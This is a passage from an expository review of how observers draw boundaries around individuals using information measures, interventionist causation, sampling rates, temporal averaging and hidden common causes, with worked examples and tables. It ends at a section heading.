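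They divide an isolated world into two parts, A and B, that communicate through a shared boundary. The boundary behaves like a row of quantum bits. Each part writes bits that the other reads. To read a bit, a part must choose an axis that defines "up". If A and B use the same axis, A reads what B wrote and gets 1 bit of information. If their axes are 45 degrees apart, A gets about 0.40 bits. If the axes are perpendicular, A sees up and down with equal probability and gets no information.

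A can also divide the boundary into sectors, such as the surroundings it watches, the surroundings it ignores and the part it uses as memory. Fields and colleagues call the choice of frame "functional or semantic, not physical", because it does not affect the interaction between A and B. B therefore cannot detect how A has divided the boundary, and may divide it differently. They also use a theorem about the limits of computation to argue that no procedure can decide in every case whether two observers share a frame.

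This undermines the assumption that Alice and Bob can start by agreeing on X₁ and X₂. The difficulty is less serious in practice than it sounds, since a problem with no general solution can still have easy cases. Two carpenters can't prove that they will always measure alike, but if their measurements match on a hundred planks, they can be reasonably confident about the next one.

Locality faces a more serious objection, because Fields and colleagues deliberately build their theory without assuming that systems exist in space and time. If they are right to do so, a rule about nearby places can't be the most basic reason for preferring some variables to others.

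In their own account, the interaction between A and B is still the same for both parts once the world is divided that way. But A and B can be treated as separate only over short periods, and only if their interaction is weak compared with what happens inside each. Over long enough times, they expect every such pair to become entangled, so that the parts no longer have separate states.

### Have different observers recovered the same variables?

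Wentworth and Lorell think that people and machines converge on the same concepts often enough to need an explanation. Babies learn a word from a handful of examples, which suggests that they had already picked out most of the things a word might mean. Engineers have successfully combined parts of different neural networks. Wentworth and Lorell also cite a 2024 study by Minyoung Huh and colleagues as a sign that modern networks largely converge on shared internal representations.

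This is some evidence that observers often find the same variables, but it does not show why. Humans have similar senses and brains, and networks may have similar designs and training data. Observers with such similar frames might agree even if the frame determined the answer. Observers with very different instruments would be a better test, especially if their records only partly overlapped.

Chan, Lang and Jenner complained in 2023 that the natural abstractions programme had produced no major empirical tests, almost two years after its founder announced a project to carry them out. *Natural Latents* added proofs and a worked calculation, but no experiment. None of this evidence concerns boundaries around individuals. Beck and Ramstead's moving-blanket algorithm came closer to testing those. Its repeated runs on Newton's cradle were comparable to observers who share the same record and assumptions,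 but they did not all produce the same boundary.

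## The view that only interventions can establish a boundary

Observers who share the same variables and a perfect record of a system can still disagree about what would happen if someone disturbed it. Bourrat thinks this matters for individuality. Krakauer and colleagues write that an individual propagates information into its future, and Bourrat takes this to mean that its earlier states help to cause its later ones. He calls a system "merely a reconstructed entity" if the environment rebuilds it at every step and it has no influence on its own next state.

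A reconstructed entity can have a high A*, as the driven system described earlier did. That system's unchanging environment caused both its present state and its next one, which was enough for the present state to predict the next.

Bourrat's remedy comes from the interventionist account of causation, which Pearl and the philosopher James Woodward developed. Roughly, X causes Y if setting X from outside, without disturbing Y's other causes, changes Y. His measure of individuality is

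Â = I(S′;Ŝ)

where the hat on S means that an experimenter sets the system's state. The experimenter must also decide how often to set each state, and the examples here use each equally often. If the environment is the only common cause of S and S′, the result of setting S to s is

p(s′|do(s)) = Σ p(e) × p(s′|s,e)

with the sum running over the states of the environment.

### Two rules behind the same data

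Let E be a fair bit that never changes, and let S always equal E. The environment might be setting the system's state at every step (S′ = E), or the system might be copying its own state (S′ = S). Both mechanisms produce the same record, with A* = 1 bit and A = 0 as in the driven case.

Now an experimenter sets S by tossing a coin and leaves E alone. If S′ = E, the system returns to the environment's value whatever the coin showed, and Â = 0. If S′ = S, the system keeps the coin's value, and Â = 1 bit.

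A longer record would not help, because S and E would still never differ. The two rules disagree only when S and E differ, and the formula above needs p(s′|s,e) for those cases. If the system then keeps its own value with probability r, every r from 0 to 1 fits the record equally well, so Â could be anything from 0 to 1 bit. A stray shock that knocked S away from E would give an observer some evidence about r without an experimenter's intervention.

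### When A gives the causal answer

Bourrat argues that A corresponds to Â in the model of Krakauer and colleagues, because holding the environment fixed removes the common cause. He adds that the two are not equal in general. The constant environment is an exception within that model, and XOR is another. With XOR and a fresh random environment, A = 1 but Â = 0, because setting S does not change the odds of the next state.

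The reason is the order of the steps. The formula for Â averages over the environment and then measures the information, while A measures the information for each state of the environment and then averages. If the experimenter sets S independently of E, the chain rule gives

I(S′;Ŝ|E) = Â + I(Ŝ;E|S′)

The left side is A measured during the experiment. The last term is zero only if the experimenter's setting and the environment are independent once the next state is known. In the XOR case, each then determines the other, so the term is 1 bit. An observer can therefore calculate Â from an ordinary record of A if the last term is zero and, in that record, S already varies independently of E and takes each state as often as in the experiment. A system that copies itself and ignores a random environment meets these conditions.

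*Quantifying system-environment synergistic information by effective information decomposition* (Yang, Pan and Zhang, 2025) calls the last term "flexibility" when the experimenter sets both S and E uniformly at random. The paper proves that this term is the synergistic part of the information under that intervention, and interprets it as the system's ability to respond to its environment. A includes this part and Â leaves it out.

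In the simulation by Krakauer and colleagues with a random environment and α = γ = 2, nothing influences both S and S′, so A* already equals Â, while A is more than twice as large. This weakens Bourrat's case for preferring A to A* when no experiment is possible. It doesn't affect his case for Â, but *Autonomy* had warned in 2008 that synergy is a problem even for a causal measure, because neither the system nor the environment alone is responsible.

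Bourrat gives a different example in which A fails. He divides time into slices long enough for the system and environment to affect each other within a slice, and divides the environment into two parts. One part, Ea, influences the system both within a slice and in the next. The system influences the other part, Eb, within a slice, and Eb influences the system in the next. The observer should hold Ea fixed because it is a common cause, but holding Eb fixed hides the influence the system has through Eb on its own later state.

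Suppose an ant lays a scent trail and later follows it, so that the trail, Eb, copies the ant's state, S, and the ant's next state copies Eb. Setting S at random gives Â = 1 bit, but A = 0, because once the trail is known, the ant's earlier state adds no information about its next one. To calculate correctly, an observer must already know which way the influences run in order to choose what to hold fixed, and the record may not supply that knowledge.

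Yang and colleagues also prefer interventions because observed scores depend on how a system started. They ran all 256 of the simplest one-dimensional cellular automata in a space of ten cells, for 200 steps from every starting pattern. For some rules, the mutual information between a cell's present and next states varied considerably with the starting pattern. Flexibility did not vary, because its formula uses only the update rule and a fixed choice of input probabilities.

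### Information flow between the parts

*Information Flows in Causal Networks* (Ay and Polani, 2006; journal version 2008) had already introduced a more general measure, which calculates the flow of information from the rules that govern each variable. Another approach would be to inject random noise into one part of a system and look for it elsewhere, as hydrologists trace a river by adding dye and looking for it downstream. But unlike flows of water, flows of information do not add up, so the noise can change the flow it was meant to measure. Nihat Ay also worked on *Autonomy* and on the theory of individuality, and Bourrat finds it surprising that the theory of individuality did not use the causal work.

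Their measure lets the experimenter set other variables as well. To find the flow from S to S′ with E imposed, the experimenter sets E to each of its values, measures how much information a set value of S then gives about S′, and averages the results. The table compares this flow, in bits, with the other measures. In the first three rows, E is a fair bit and S equals E until someone intervenes. The third rule is adapted from an example by Ay and Polani.

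| Rule | A* | A | Â | Flow with E imposed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| S′ = E | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| S′ = S | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| S′ = S if S and E match, otherwise a coin toss | 1 | 0 | 0.19 | 0.31 |
| S′ = S XOR E, fresh E each step | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

In the XOR row, Â is zero because an experimenter who ignores the environment sees no effect from changing S. The flow is 1 bit because changing S always changes the outcome when the environment is held fixed. So two experimenters who agree on every fact about the rule could still disagree about whether S is an individual.

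Another of their examples bears on where to draw a boundary. Two bits, X and Y, start with opposite values and alternate forever. Either each bit copies the other (X′ = Y and Y′ = X), or each flips itself and ignores the other. Both mechanisms produce the same record, and the transfer entropy is zero in both cases. An observer who searched partitions would find A* = 1 and nC = 0 for X alone and would gain nothing by adding Y, so the search would stop at X. That boundary is sensible if each bit flips itself, but not if the bits copy each other, because then a change to X appears next in Y and has no effect on X's own next state. Ay and Polani's measure gives a flow of 1 bit from Y to X when the bits copy each other and 0 when they do not.

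Doubrovinski uses interventions to follow individuals that move and divide. Two exact copies of a pattern have identical contents, so no measure of the contents alone can distinguish them, but disturbing one need not affect the other's future. In his theory, an earlier region transmits to a later one if a short program can locate the later region and if the later region's state nearly determines what the experimenter put in the earlier one. The second condition must hold for at least three quarters of the possible replacements for the earlier region's contents. Interventions also solve a problem with simple patterns, whose contents are so easy to describe that a drifting patch of empty space can be mistaken for their continuation. Disturbing the original pattern leaves no trace in the empty patch.

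He also proves that a list of which interventions make a difference is not enough on its own. For example, X XOR Y and X AND Y both depend on X and on Y. But if Y is a fair bit with a known value, changing X always changes X XOR Y, while it changes X AND Y only when Y is 1, which is half the time.

### Changing the rules to find an agent

*Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) intervenes on the values of variables and on how the variables affect one another. It defines agents roughly as systems that would change their policy if their actions influenced the world differently. A rock that happens to be the right size to block a pipe reduces the flow of water very well, but it is not an agent under this definition because it would not adapt if the pipe were wider.

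Their main example is a mouse that can go left or right on ice. It ends up where it meant to go with probability 0.75 and slips the other way otherwise. The cheese is on the right with probability 0.9, so going right gives the mouse a 70% chance of getting it and going left gives 30%. If an experimenter moves the cheese so that it is usually on the left, and the mouse has time to learn this, the better choice reverses. The procedure has three stages:

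1. The experimenter holds everything else fixed, changes one rule, such as the chance of slipping, and checks whether another rule, such as how the mouse chooses, changes in response.

2. The experimenter then cuts connections. If the mouse's position no longer affects whether it gets the cheese, the mouse stops adapting to the ice, so it wanted the position only for the sake of the cheese. If its choice no longer affects anything, it stops adapting to the location of the cheese too.

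3. Variables whose rules adapt for the sake of something downstream count as decisions, and the things they adapt for count as goals. Connected decisions and goals belong to one agent.

Kenton and colleagues prove that this procedure finds the right decisions, goals and agents under several assumptions, including that agents always choose optimally and that the experimenter can give each variable any rule. The procedure can put a boundary in unexpected places. A finished thermostat is not an agent, because it would not adapt if someone rewired the heater to cool the room. Its designers would have built it differently had they known about the rewiring, so the thermostat and the process that created it together count as an agent. The procedure also merges a human and a robot that share a goal into a single agent, which Kenton and colleagues regard as an error.

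They accept that the labels are "frame-dependent". If the experimenter leaves the cheese out of the mouse example, the procedure labels the mouse's position as the goal. If a decision is missing from the list of variables, the procedure can label its immediate effects as decisions. This supports Abel and colleagues' claim that causal methods do not remove the choice of frame. The choice also matters for the two metal blocks discussed earlier. Setting one block's temperature while leaving the other's alone is a different physical act from setting their average temperature while leaving the difference alone. Experimenters who use the two temperatures will find that each block influences the other, while those who use the average and difference will find that neither quantity influences the other.

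### What an experimenter can actually do

Coarse variables can make an intervention ambiguous. Suppose a system contains two switches, and an observer records only whether at least one is on. At every step the first switch keeps its position and the second turns off. If an experimenter uses the first switch to turn the variable on, it stays on, so Â = 1 bit. If the experimenter uses the second switch, the variable always goes off, so Â = 0, even though it was set to the same values in both cases. Kenton and colleagues advise using only variables that one clearly knows how to measure and set. This is good advice, but it excludes many of the summaries that biologists use for whole organisms.

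An experimenter may also be unable to set one variable without disturbing others. Assuming that every hidden variable can be intervened on separately is "highly restrictive" in many systems, according to research from Mila, an AI institute in Montreal. If interventions affect groups of variables together, the experimenter may recover only a coarser causal model.

The number of experiments is another obstacle. The basic procedure in *Discovering Agents* sets every variable except one and measures the remaining one. With 20 two-valued variables, this could require 10,485,760 different settings, each repeated often enough to estimate a probability. Faster methods usually need stronger assumptions.

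Many of the relevant experiments are impossible, such as resetting a whole ant colony to a random state, or unethical, such as doing the same to a person's brain. Bourrat himself calls an intervention an idealisation that never occurs in the real world, and counts randomised trials among the closest approximations. Without a trial, an observer can sometimes calculate the effect of an intervention from ordinary data, but only by assuming a causal diagram, and an unmeasured cause can make the answer wrong. *Causal Information Exchange as a Necessary Condition for Adaptive Regulation* (2026), which proposes perturbation tests for life and agency, adds that different ways of analysing the same kind of disturbance may give different results.

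Even a perfect experiment would not solve the problem of parts and wholes described earlier, because half of a body can have as high an Â for its size as the whole body, and so can the body together with something unrelated. An experimenter could exclude the unrelated thing by requiring information to flow between the parts of an individual. But organisms also exchange information with their food, their nests and one another, so the experimenter would have to decide how much flow makes two things parts of the same individual.

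## How sampling rate and averaging over time change the measured flow

How much information flows between two things also depends on how often an observer looks at them. Krakauer and colleagues concede that the choice of time scale "will be instrumentally critical", and they count a system's self-prediction only "for a preferred interval of time", but they give no rule for choosing the interval. If boundaries are facts about the world, either a boundary found at one time step should hold at another, or there should be a good reason to trust one step over the rest.

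The boundary around the two bits that swap values at every step (X′ = Y and Y′ = X) depends on how often the observer records them. An observer who records every step draws it around the pair, as in the earlier example. An observer who records every second step always finds each bit unchanged, so X alone has A* = 1 and nC = 0, and the search stops at X. Recording every third step gives the pair again, and recording every fourth step gives the single bits.

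In this case we have good reason to trust the faster observer, who can reconstruct the slower observer's record by deleting every second entry, whereas the slower observer can't recover the entries they missed. But recording as fast as possible isn't a safe rule.

### Very short and very long steps

Take the process x′ = 0.9x + noise from the earlier discussion of frames. After k steps the correlation between x and its starting value is 0.9ᵏ, so its self-prediction is

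A*(k) = ½ log₂ [ 1 / (1 − 0.9²ᵏ) ]

This gives 1.20 bits at one step, 0.31 at five and 0.09 at ten. If the search over partitions subtracts a penalty of 0.3 bits for each variable, it includes x inside a boundary at up to five steps and excludes it at six.

To see what happens at very short steps, let u and v be the temperatures of the two metal blocks in contact. Suppose they change continuously, and count the original time step as 1. With u as the system and v as the environment, the measures are:

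| Time step | A* (bits) | nC (bits) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 3.39 | 0.005 |
| 0.1 | 1.80 | 0.047 |
| 1 | 0.65 | 0.17 |
| 10 | 0.06 | 0.013 |

At a hundredth of a step, the block looks like an almost perfectly closed individual, because hardly any heat has time to cross from its neighbour. A* grows without limit as the step shrinks further. At ten steps, the block's state no longer depends much on its earlier state, and its neighbour's influence has faded too.

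Like nC in the metal blocks, Granger causality can rise and then fall as the observer predicts further ahead. Barnett and Seth (2016), in *Detectability of Granger causality for subsampled continuous-time neurophysiological processes*, proved that in a broad class of continuous linear processes, Granger causality vanishes when the observer predicts only an instant ahead or very far ahead. Unless there is no influence at all, it reaches a maximum somewhere between. So an observer using the finest possible record would find each variable in such a process to be nearly a separate individual.

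### Skipping observations

For a linear process with several variables, the rule is z′ = Mz + noise, where z lists the variables and M is a table of coefficients. Applying the rule twice gives

z″ = M²z + M × (first noise) + second noise

An observer who records every second step therefore recovers M² instead of M.

Suppose X influences Z one step later, and Z influences Y one step after that, each with a coefficient of 0.8, and none of the three depends on its own past. For an observer who records every second step, the coefficients are those of M², whose only nonzero entry is a direct link from X to Y of 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64. If all the noises have equal variance, this observer measures 0.16 bits passing from X to Y and finds no links to or from Z, even though Z carries all of that information. A boundary drawn from this record might include X and Y and leave Z outside. An observer who records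 every third step sees three unrelated sources of noise.

Skipping can also hide a real influence between two variables. Let

x′ = ax + noise

y′ = cx + by + noise

Over two steps, x affects y by two routes. It can persist for a step and then act on y, which contributes ca, or act on y at once and persist there, which contributes cb. The total effect is c(a + b), which is zero when b = −a. With a = 0.5, b = −0.5 and c = 0.8, the flow from x to y is 0.42 bits over one step, exactly zero over two and 0.02 bits over three.

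The record at two steps still contains a trace of the influence, a correlation of 0.26 between the unpredictable parts of x and y, because the same skipped shock to x reached both. Barnett and Seth discuss a "strong" form of Granger causality, due to Victor Solo, which counts this same-instant correlation together with the delayed flow. Skipping observations does not change whether strong causality exists. But the observer can't generally separate the directed part from the undirected part, so strong causality can show that x and y are connected without showing which influences the other.

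In this example, skipping never creates a flow from y back to x, because the coefficient for that direction is zero in both M and M². Abeysinghe and Rajaguru (2004) report that skipping also preserves direction for stationary series, whose statistics stay the same over time. But they find that for series that wander without settling around an average, skipping can make a one-way influence look two-way, even when the observer analyses only the changes between successive observations. The distortion is generally worst when the gap between observations is just longer than the real delay.

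Financial data give some idea of the size of the effect. Rajaguru, O'Neill and Abeysinghe's *Does Systematic Sampling Preserve Granger Causality* (2018) tested for influence between the S&P 500 share index and the VIX, an index of expected market volatility. At 15-second intervals, 231 of 1,249 cases showed no influence in either direction. The number rose to 515 at one minute, 670 at five minutes and 964 at ten. Part of the rise may reflect lost data, since a ten-minute record has a fortieth as many observations as a 15-second record of the same period.

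### When the influence takes time to arrive

To find out when a brain recording would miss a real influence, Barnett and Seth analyzed a model in which the influence was known. A signal Y drives a signal X after a delay of 30 milliseconds, and the effect of each signal's own past fades within a few milliseconds. Their formulas imply that, for an observer with a continuous record, Y's past adds about 0.16 bits to a prediction of X 30 milliseconds ahead, which is close to the maximum. For a prediction 60 milliseconds ahead, it adds about 0.0002 bits.

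On the way to this peak, the measured flow dips sharply for sampling intervals between 15 and 30 milliseconds. The most useful value of Y for predicting X is the one from 30 milliseconds earlier. Sampling every 20 milliseconds misses it, providing only the values from 20 and 40 milliseconds earlier, while sampling every 30 milliseconds captures it. Slower sampling can therefore reveal an influence that faster sampling misses. Barnett and Seth call the favourable intervals "sweet spots" and the unfavourable ones "black spots". They found no false flow from X to Y at any interval, but they caution that more realistic models may behave differently.

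They also describe two earlier studies. In 2013, Seth, Chorley and Barnett showed that slow sampling can severely degrade Granger analysis of functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI), which tracks blood oxygen and takes readings much further apart than the underlying neural events. In 2014, Zhou and colleagues found that estimated influence rose and fell regularly as they changed the sampling rate. It nearly vanished at some rates, and at some rates influences appeared that did not exist. Zhou and colleagues traced the regular pattern to rhythms in the signals, whereas the dip in Barnett and Seth's model comes from the delay. An observer who sees the flow disappear at one rate would have to work out whether the cause was rhythms in the signals, a delay, or the absence of any influence.

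### Averaging is a different problem

Many instruments add up or average everything that happens between one reading and the next, instead of taking a reading at an instant. Economists make the same distinction between flows, such as income over a month, and stocks, such as the money in circulation on a given day.

Suppose x is a fresh random number at every step and y copies it one step late (y′ = x). If the observer averages both over blocks of k steps, the two averages in each block share k − 1 of their k values. Their correlation is (k − 1)/k, while the correlation between y's average and x's previous average is only 1/k.

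| Steps in each average | Correlation at the same instant | Correlation with x's previous average |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 10 | 0.90 | 0.10 |
| 100 | 0.99 | 0.01 |

As an observer averages over longer periods, a delayed influence with a clear direction turns into a simultaneous correlation with no direction. An observer who skipped observations instead of averaging them would find neither a delayed nor a simultaneous correlation.

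Averaging can also create a measured flow in the wrong direction. Suppose again that x′ = 0.9x + noise and that y copies x one step late. Nothing outside x influences it, and y adds nothing to the prediction of x, whether the observer samples every step or every second step. But if the observer averages both series in pairs, y's latest average adds 0.05 bits to the prediction of x's next average, given x's latest average. With the complete histories of both averaged series, y adds about 0.10 bits.

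This happens because x's average blends an older value with a newer one, and the newer one is better for predicting what comes next. Since y's average contains the older value, it helps the observer work out the newer one. To describe averages correctly, a model needs moving-average terms, which account for past shocks, as well as terms for past values. Adding them doesn't remove the false flow, because it is a real property of the averages. In a search that required nC to fall, this flow would therefore count in favor of including y in the same individual as x, although y only copies x and never affects it.

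Breitung and Swanson (2001), in *Temporal Aggregation and Causality in Multiple Time Series Models*, proved that delayed influence disappears in stationary linear processes generally, because the correlation between one average and the next shrinks towards zero as the averages get longer. What remains of the causal structure appears as correlation within the same interval, and they wanted to know when that correlation could still be trusted.

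Averaging over time can mislead when two variables influence a third. If x′ = ay + bz + noise, and y and z are independent, then the long-run averages of y and z have a covariance of −ab/(a² + b² + 1) once the average of x is known. With a = b = 1 and noises of equal variance, this is a correlation of −0.5. Two independent coin tosses become dependent in the same way once we know whether they match. Breitung and Swanson proved that averaging produces no false link of this kind between two variables if neither influences the other and at least one of them influences nothing else in the system. Their proof assumes that the observer has recorded everything relevant and that the original noises are independent.

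They also tested how long the averages must be for this result to be a good guide. They simulated a chain of three variables. At each step, each variable kept a fraction a of its own value and received half of the previous variable's value. They used 100 averages to test for a direct link between the first and third variables. There was none, so a test at the 5% level should have reported one about 5% of the time.

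| Steps in each average | No memory (a = 0) | a = 0.4 | a = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 7% | 16% | 61% |
| 10 | 7% | 10% | 95% |
| 50 | 7% | 7% | 80% |
| 500 | 7% | 7% | 11% |

The percentages come from 10,000 simulations for each setting, or 2,000 for the longest averages. With little memory, the test was nearly right even for short averages. With a strong memory, it found a false link almost every time at ten steps and still too often at 500. This is a problem for the theory of individuality, because a high A* indicates a strong memory.

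Economists have argued for decades over whether the money supply helps to predict income or output. Harvey and Stock, in *Estimating higher-order continuous time autoregressions*, fitted a continuous-time model to monthly American data from 1960 to 1985 and found some support for the view that money's predictive role is partly an effect of averaging over time. McCrorie and Chambers (2004), in *Granger Causality and the Sampling of Economic Processes*, repeated the test for money and income with the exact restrictions that averaging imposes on the data, with approximate restrictions and with none, and concluded that the exact restrictions are important. *Temporal Aggregation, Causality Distortions, and a Sign Rule* adds that averaging can also hide influence, by erasing one direction of a real two-way influence so that it looks one-way.

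### Transfer entropy as a rate

One way to escape the choice of time step is to do without steps. Transfer entropy is an amount of information per step, and it shrinks to zero as the step does. Spinney, Prokopenko and Lizier (2016), in *Transfer entropy in continuous time*, therefore divide by the length of the step before letting it shrink:

rate(Y→X) = limit, as dt → 0, of (1/dt) × average of log₂ [ p(x at t + dt | pasts of X and Y) / p(x at t + dt | past of X) ]

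The result is in bits per second, and adding it up over an interval gives the total information transferred in that time.

They were thinking particularly of nerve cells, which fire brief spikes at irregular moments. Researchers usually divide time into bins and note which bins contain a spike. Wide bins can't show any interaction that happens within a bin. Bins of a millisecond or less avoid this, but a cell's firing may depend on tens or hundreds of milliseconds of history. With one-millisecond bins, 100 milliseconds of one cell's history could have about 10³⁰ different patterns, and no recording could sample more than a tiny fraction of them.

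In continuous time, the observer only has to compare two firing rates at each spike of the target cell. One is the rate expected from both cells' pasts, and the other is the rate expected from the target's past alone. The average flow is the sum of the logarithms of the first rate divided by the second, divided by the length of the recording. Suppose a source switches on and off at random, spending half its time in each state, and switches too quickly for the target's own spikes to reveal its state. The target fires at 20 spikes a second when the source is on and never when it is off. An observer who sees only the target expects 10 spikes a second throughout. The ratio is therefore 2 at every spike, so each spike contributes 1 bit. The target averages 10 spikes a second, which gives a flow of 10 bits a second.

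This removes one arbitrary choice, but the rate measures something different from the measures above. In Barnett and Seth's model with independent noises, the Granger version of the rate is √(b² + c²) − b, where b is how quickly the influence of Y's past on Y decays and c is the strength of Y's effect on X. With their numbers, the transfer entropy is about 0.03 bits per millisecond, and the 30-millisecond delay doesn't affect it. For an observer who keeps receiving new data on Y, this adds up to 1.8 bits over 60 milliseconds. But for an observer who has to predict X 60 milliseconds ahead, Y's past up to the time of the forecast adds only 0.0002 bits.

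A theory of individuality needs to specify which of the two it refers to, and the choice isn't obvious. Using a rate also doesn't fully solve the problem, because in processes like the metal blocks, nC has a finite rate but A* grows without limit as the step shrinks, so there is no matching rate of self-prediction to compare it with.

### Recovering fast dynamics from a slow record

If an observer skipped every second step and found M², it may seem that taking the square root would recover M. The trouble is that a table of numbers can have several square roots. For the metal blocks, recording every second step gives

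u″ = 0.41u + 0.40v + noise

with the same rule for v when u and v change places. At least two one-step rules fit:

u′ = 0.5u + 0.4v + noise

u′ = 0.4u + 0.5v + noise

With Gaussian noise, the slow records from these rules are statistically identical. Under the first rule, nC is 0.17 bits and the block depends mainly on itself. Under the second, nC is 0.25 bits and the block depends mainly on its neighbour. Reversing the signs of all the coefficients gives two more rules that fit just as well. The slow record alone can't distinguish these four rules, but someone who knows that heat spreads smoothly can reject all but the first, because the others make the blocks' average temperature or their difference change sign at every step.

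Non-Gaussian noise can help recover the fast influences from a slow record. The unpredictable part of a slow record combines two shocks. Gaussian shocks always combine into another Gaussian, which hides how they were mixed, while other shocks leave a distinctive shape. *P-stationary structural equation modeling* (2026) describes methods that use this shape. They need strong assumptions, namely that the relations are linear, influences take no more than one fast step, the noise isn't Gaussian, and the fast step is the true time scale on which causes act. The last assumption is hard to justify for heat or blood flow, which have no natural time step. The paper relaxes the common assumption that an influence has constant strength by letting the strength vary in a regular cycle.

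Another approach tries to recover only which variables influence which, not the exact coefficients. *Rate-Agnostic Structure Learning* makes no assumption about how many steps the observer skipped. *Causal Graph Recovery in Neuroimaging through Answer Set Programming* (2025) reports that a later version handles networks of over 100 variables and runs 1,000 times faster than before, using extra constraints on groups of variables that all influence one another. A network of this kind could show that Z belongs between X and Y in the earlier chain, but it would not provide values of A* or nC.

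It is often easier to collect the data differently. Regular gaps are the hard case, and *ITSY* (2026), a method for irregular records, treats them as a separate problem with known theoretical difficulties. Its experiments remove less than half of the observations at random. Even with half missing, about a quarter of the neighbouring pairs survive, so the observer still sees some changes over a single step. For the swapping bits, a few such pairs would show that the bits trade places. Mixed-frequency methods are also meant to preserve information, by using each series at its recorded rate instead of reducing them all to the slowest. They help only if at least one series is fast enough to show the influence.

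Because averaging turns delayed influences into same-instant correlations, *On the Three Demons in Causality in Finance* (2024) proposes applying methods designed for same-instant causes to averaged data and treating the results as evidence about the original delays. The false link between y and z in Breitung and Swanson's example shows why the method must allow for two variables that share an effect. McCrorie and Chambers instead start from a continuous model and work out how averaging would affect it. This approach is only as good as the model, and Barnett and Seth reject fitting such models to brain data for now because existing theory doesn't cover influences spread over many different delays.

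None of these remedies is yet a general solution. In *Rethinking Chronological Causal Discovery with Signal Processing*, Butler, Machlanski and colleagues (2026) found that classical and recent causal discovery methods were still sensitive to the sampling rate and to the length of the window of past observations.

### Scanning many time steps

An observer who doesn't know the right time step can try a range of them and look for boundaries that stay in the same place. Unlike the remedies above, this doesn't require recovering information lost from the record.

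The scan can't use time steps shorter than the interval of the original recording, so it may miss a fast process altogether. The observer also can't just pick the step with the highest score, because A* is highest at the shortest step for any process like the metal blocks. Barnett and Seth recommend choosing sampling rates based on what is known about the system, such as how long signals take to travel between brain areas. That is good advice for a neuroscientist, but a visitor to an exoplanet wouldn't have that knowledge.

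The observer may also find more than one stable boundary. Krakauer and colleagues could accept a cell that stands out over minutes and a colony that stands out over months as nested individuals. The swapping bits are harder for them to explain. The boundary keeps alternating between the pair and the single bits as the sampling interval grows, and the single bits stand out only when the observer's samples miss the moments when the values are swapped.

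## How hidden common causes produce false information flow

Even an observer who has found the right time step can measure a flow that doesn't exist, because something unrecorded may drive both variables being studied. Suppose a hidden source, W, produces a fair random bit at every step. Each bit reaches X after one step and Y after two, so Y always has the value X had one step earlier.

Y's past doesn't help predict its next bit, but X's present bit predicts it perfectly. The transfer entropy from X to Y is therefore 1 bit, the maximum for a single bit. A system in which Y copies X would produce the same record. But if an experimenter set X by tossing a coin, Y would keep following W, and the apparent flow would disappear.

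The delays determine the direction of the false flow. If W's bits reached Y first, the flow would seem to run from Y to X. If they reached both at once, X and Y would always match, so they would share 1 bit of mutual information at each instant, but the transfer entropy would be zero in both directions.

Recording W solves the problem if the observer keeps enough of its history. Y's next value is the bit that W held one step ago, so W's present state doesn't help predict it. An observer who accounts only for the present state still measures 1 bit flowing from X to Y, and the measured flow falls to zero once W's previous state is included. When W is hidden, the observer can't make this correction, unlike in Bourrat's case of a system that its environment rebuilds at every step, where the common cause was recorded.

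Geiger, Zhang and colleagues (2014), in *Causal Inference by Identification of Vector Autoregressive Processes with Hidden Components*, give an example with noise and memory. Two measured series, A and B, have a hidden driver, H:

A′ = 0.9A + 0.5H + noise

B′ = 0.1A + 0.1B + 0.8H + noise

H′ = 0.9H + noise

B has no influence on A, but a regression on A and B alone gives B a weight of 0.35 in predicting A. It gives A a weight of only 0.08 in predicting B, which A does influence. If the noises are Gaussian, the measured flow with one step of history is 0.14 bits from B to A and 0.05 bits from A to B. An observer would conclude that B mainly drives A, although the only direct influence between them runs from A to B. This happens because B depends little on its own past and so reflects H's recent behavior, which makes B a good predictor of H's next effect on A.

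### Two separate systems that look like one

A search over partitions can merge two systems that never affect each other. In the random-bit example, suppose the observer starts with Y as the system and X as its environment. Y does not predict itself and X predicts it perfectly, so A* = 0 and nC = 1. If the observer moves X inside the boundary, A* rises to 1 bit and nC falls to 0. Krakauer and colleagues take this pattern as grounds for including a variable.

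The remedies for oversized systems don't help. With a penalty of 0.3 bits per variable, the net score still rises from −0.3 to 0.4, and the average per variable rises from 0 to 0.5. By this measure, two flowers that open after sunrise, one always an hour after the other, could count as one individual. Two AI models with the same training data could look coupled for a similar reason. The result also depends on where the search begins. If it begins with X, nC is already zero and cannot fall, so an observer who requires nC to fall stops at X.

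### When a missing variable hides a real influence

A hidden common cause can also cancel a real influence. Suppose doctors give larger doses of a drug to sicker patients. Let W be the severity of the illness, X the dose and Y the patient's improvement:

X = W + other variation in the dose

Y′ = X − 2W + noise

Each extra unit of the drug improves the outcome by one unit. But if severity W, the other variation and the noise are independent Gaussians with variance 1, the covariance between dose and outcome and the transfer entropy from X to Y are both zero. An observer who also records severity finds a flow of 0.5 bits. An exact balance would be a coincidence, but a near balance could leave a flow too faint to detect in ordinary data.

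With XOR, the strengths do not need to balance. Let X and Z be independent streams of fair random bits, and let Y′ = X XOR Z. X and Y look unrelated to an observer who has not recorded Z, even though changing X always changes Y.

### A flow with no single source

James, Barnett and Crutchfield (2015), in *Information Flows?*, argue that transfer entropy can mislead even when nothing is hidden. They define a flow from X to Y as information now in Y that was caused only by X's past. In their two-series example, Y′ = X XOR Y, and X is a fresh random bit at each step. The 1 bit about Y's next state comes from X and Y together, but with transfer entropy it is counted as flow from X.

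An example with three series uses the rule Y′ = X XOR Z. The transfer entropy to Y is zero from either source. Causation entropy, a variant that also takes the third series into account, gives 1 bit from each. Y has only 1 bit of entropy, so adding the two flows would count the same bit twice.

James and colleagues attribute the problem to a common misreading of conditional mutual information. I(X;Y|Z) includes a synergistic part, but people often read it as only what X and Y share after removing Z's contribution. In their view, only the part unique to X might count as a flow, and measuring it would require settling how to define the parts, which is disputed. They don't object to transfer entropy as a measure of how much one series reduces uncertainty about another.

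They also suspect that Ay and Polani's measure, which uses interventions, has the same fault. This seems less serious for drawing boundaries, because changing X does change Y in the XOR system, so an observer has a reason to connect them even if no bit belongs to X alone. Methods that examine variables in pairs have a more serious problem. When Y′ = X XOR Z, a search that adds one variable at a time stops too early, as it did with the ring of three bits, because adding only X or only Z to the system Y does not improve its scores. James and colleagues would represent such systems with hypergraphs, in which a single link can join three or more variables.

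### Why recording more variables can make things worse

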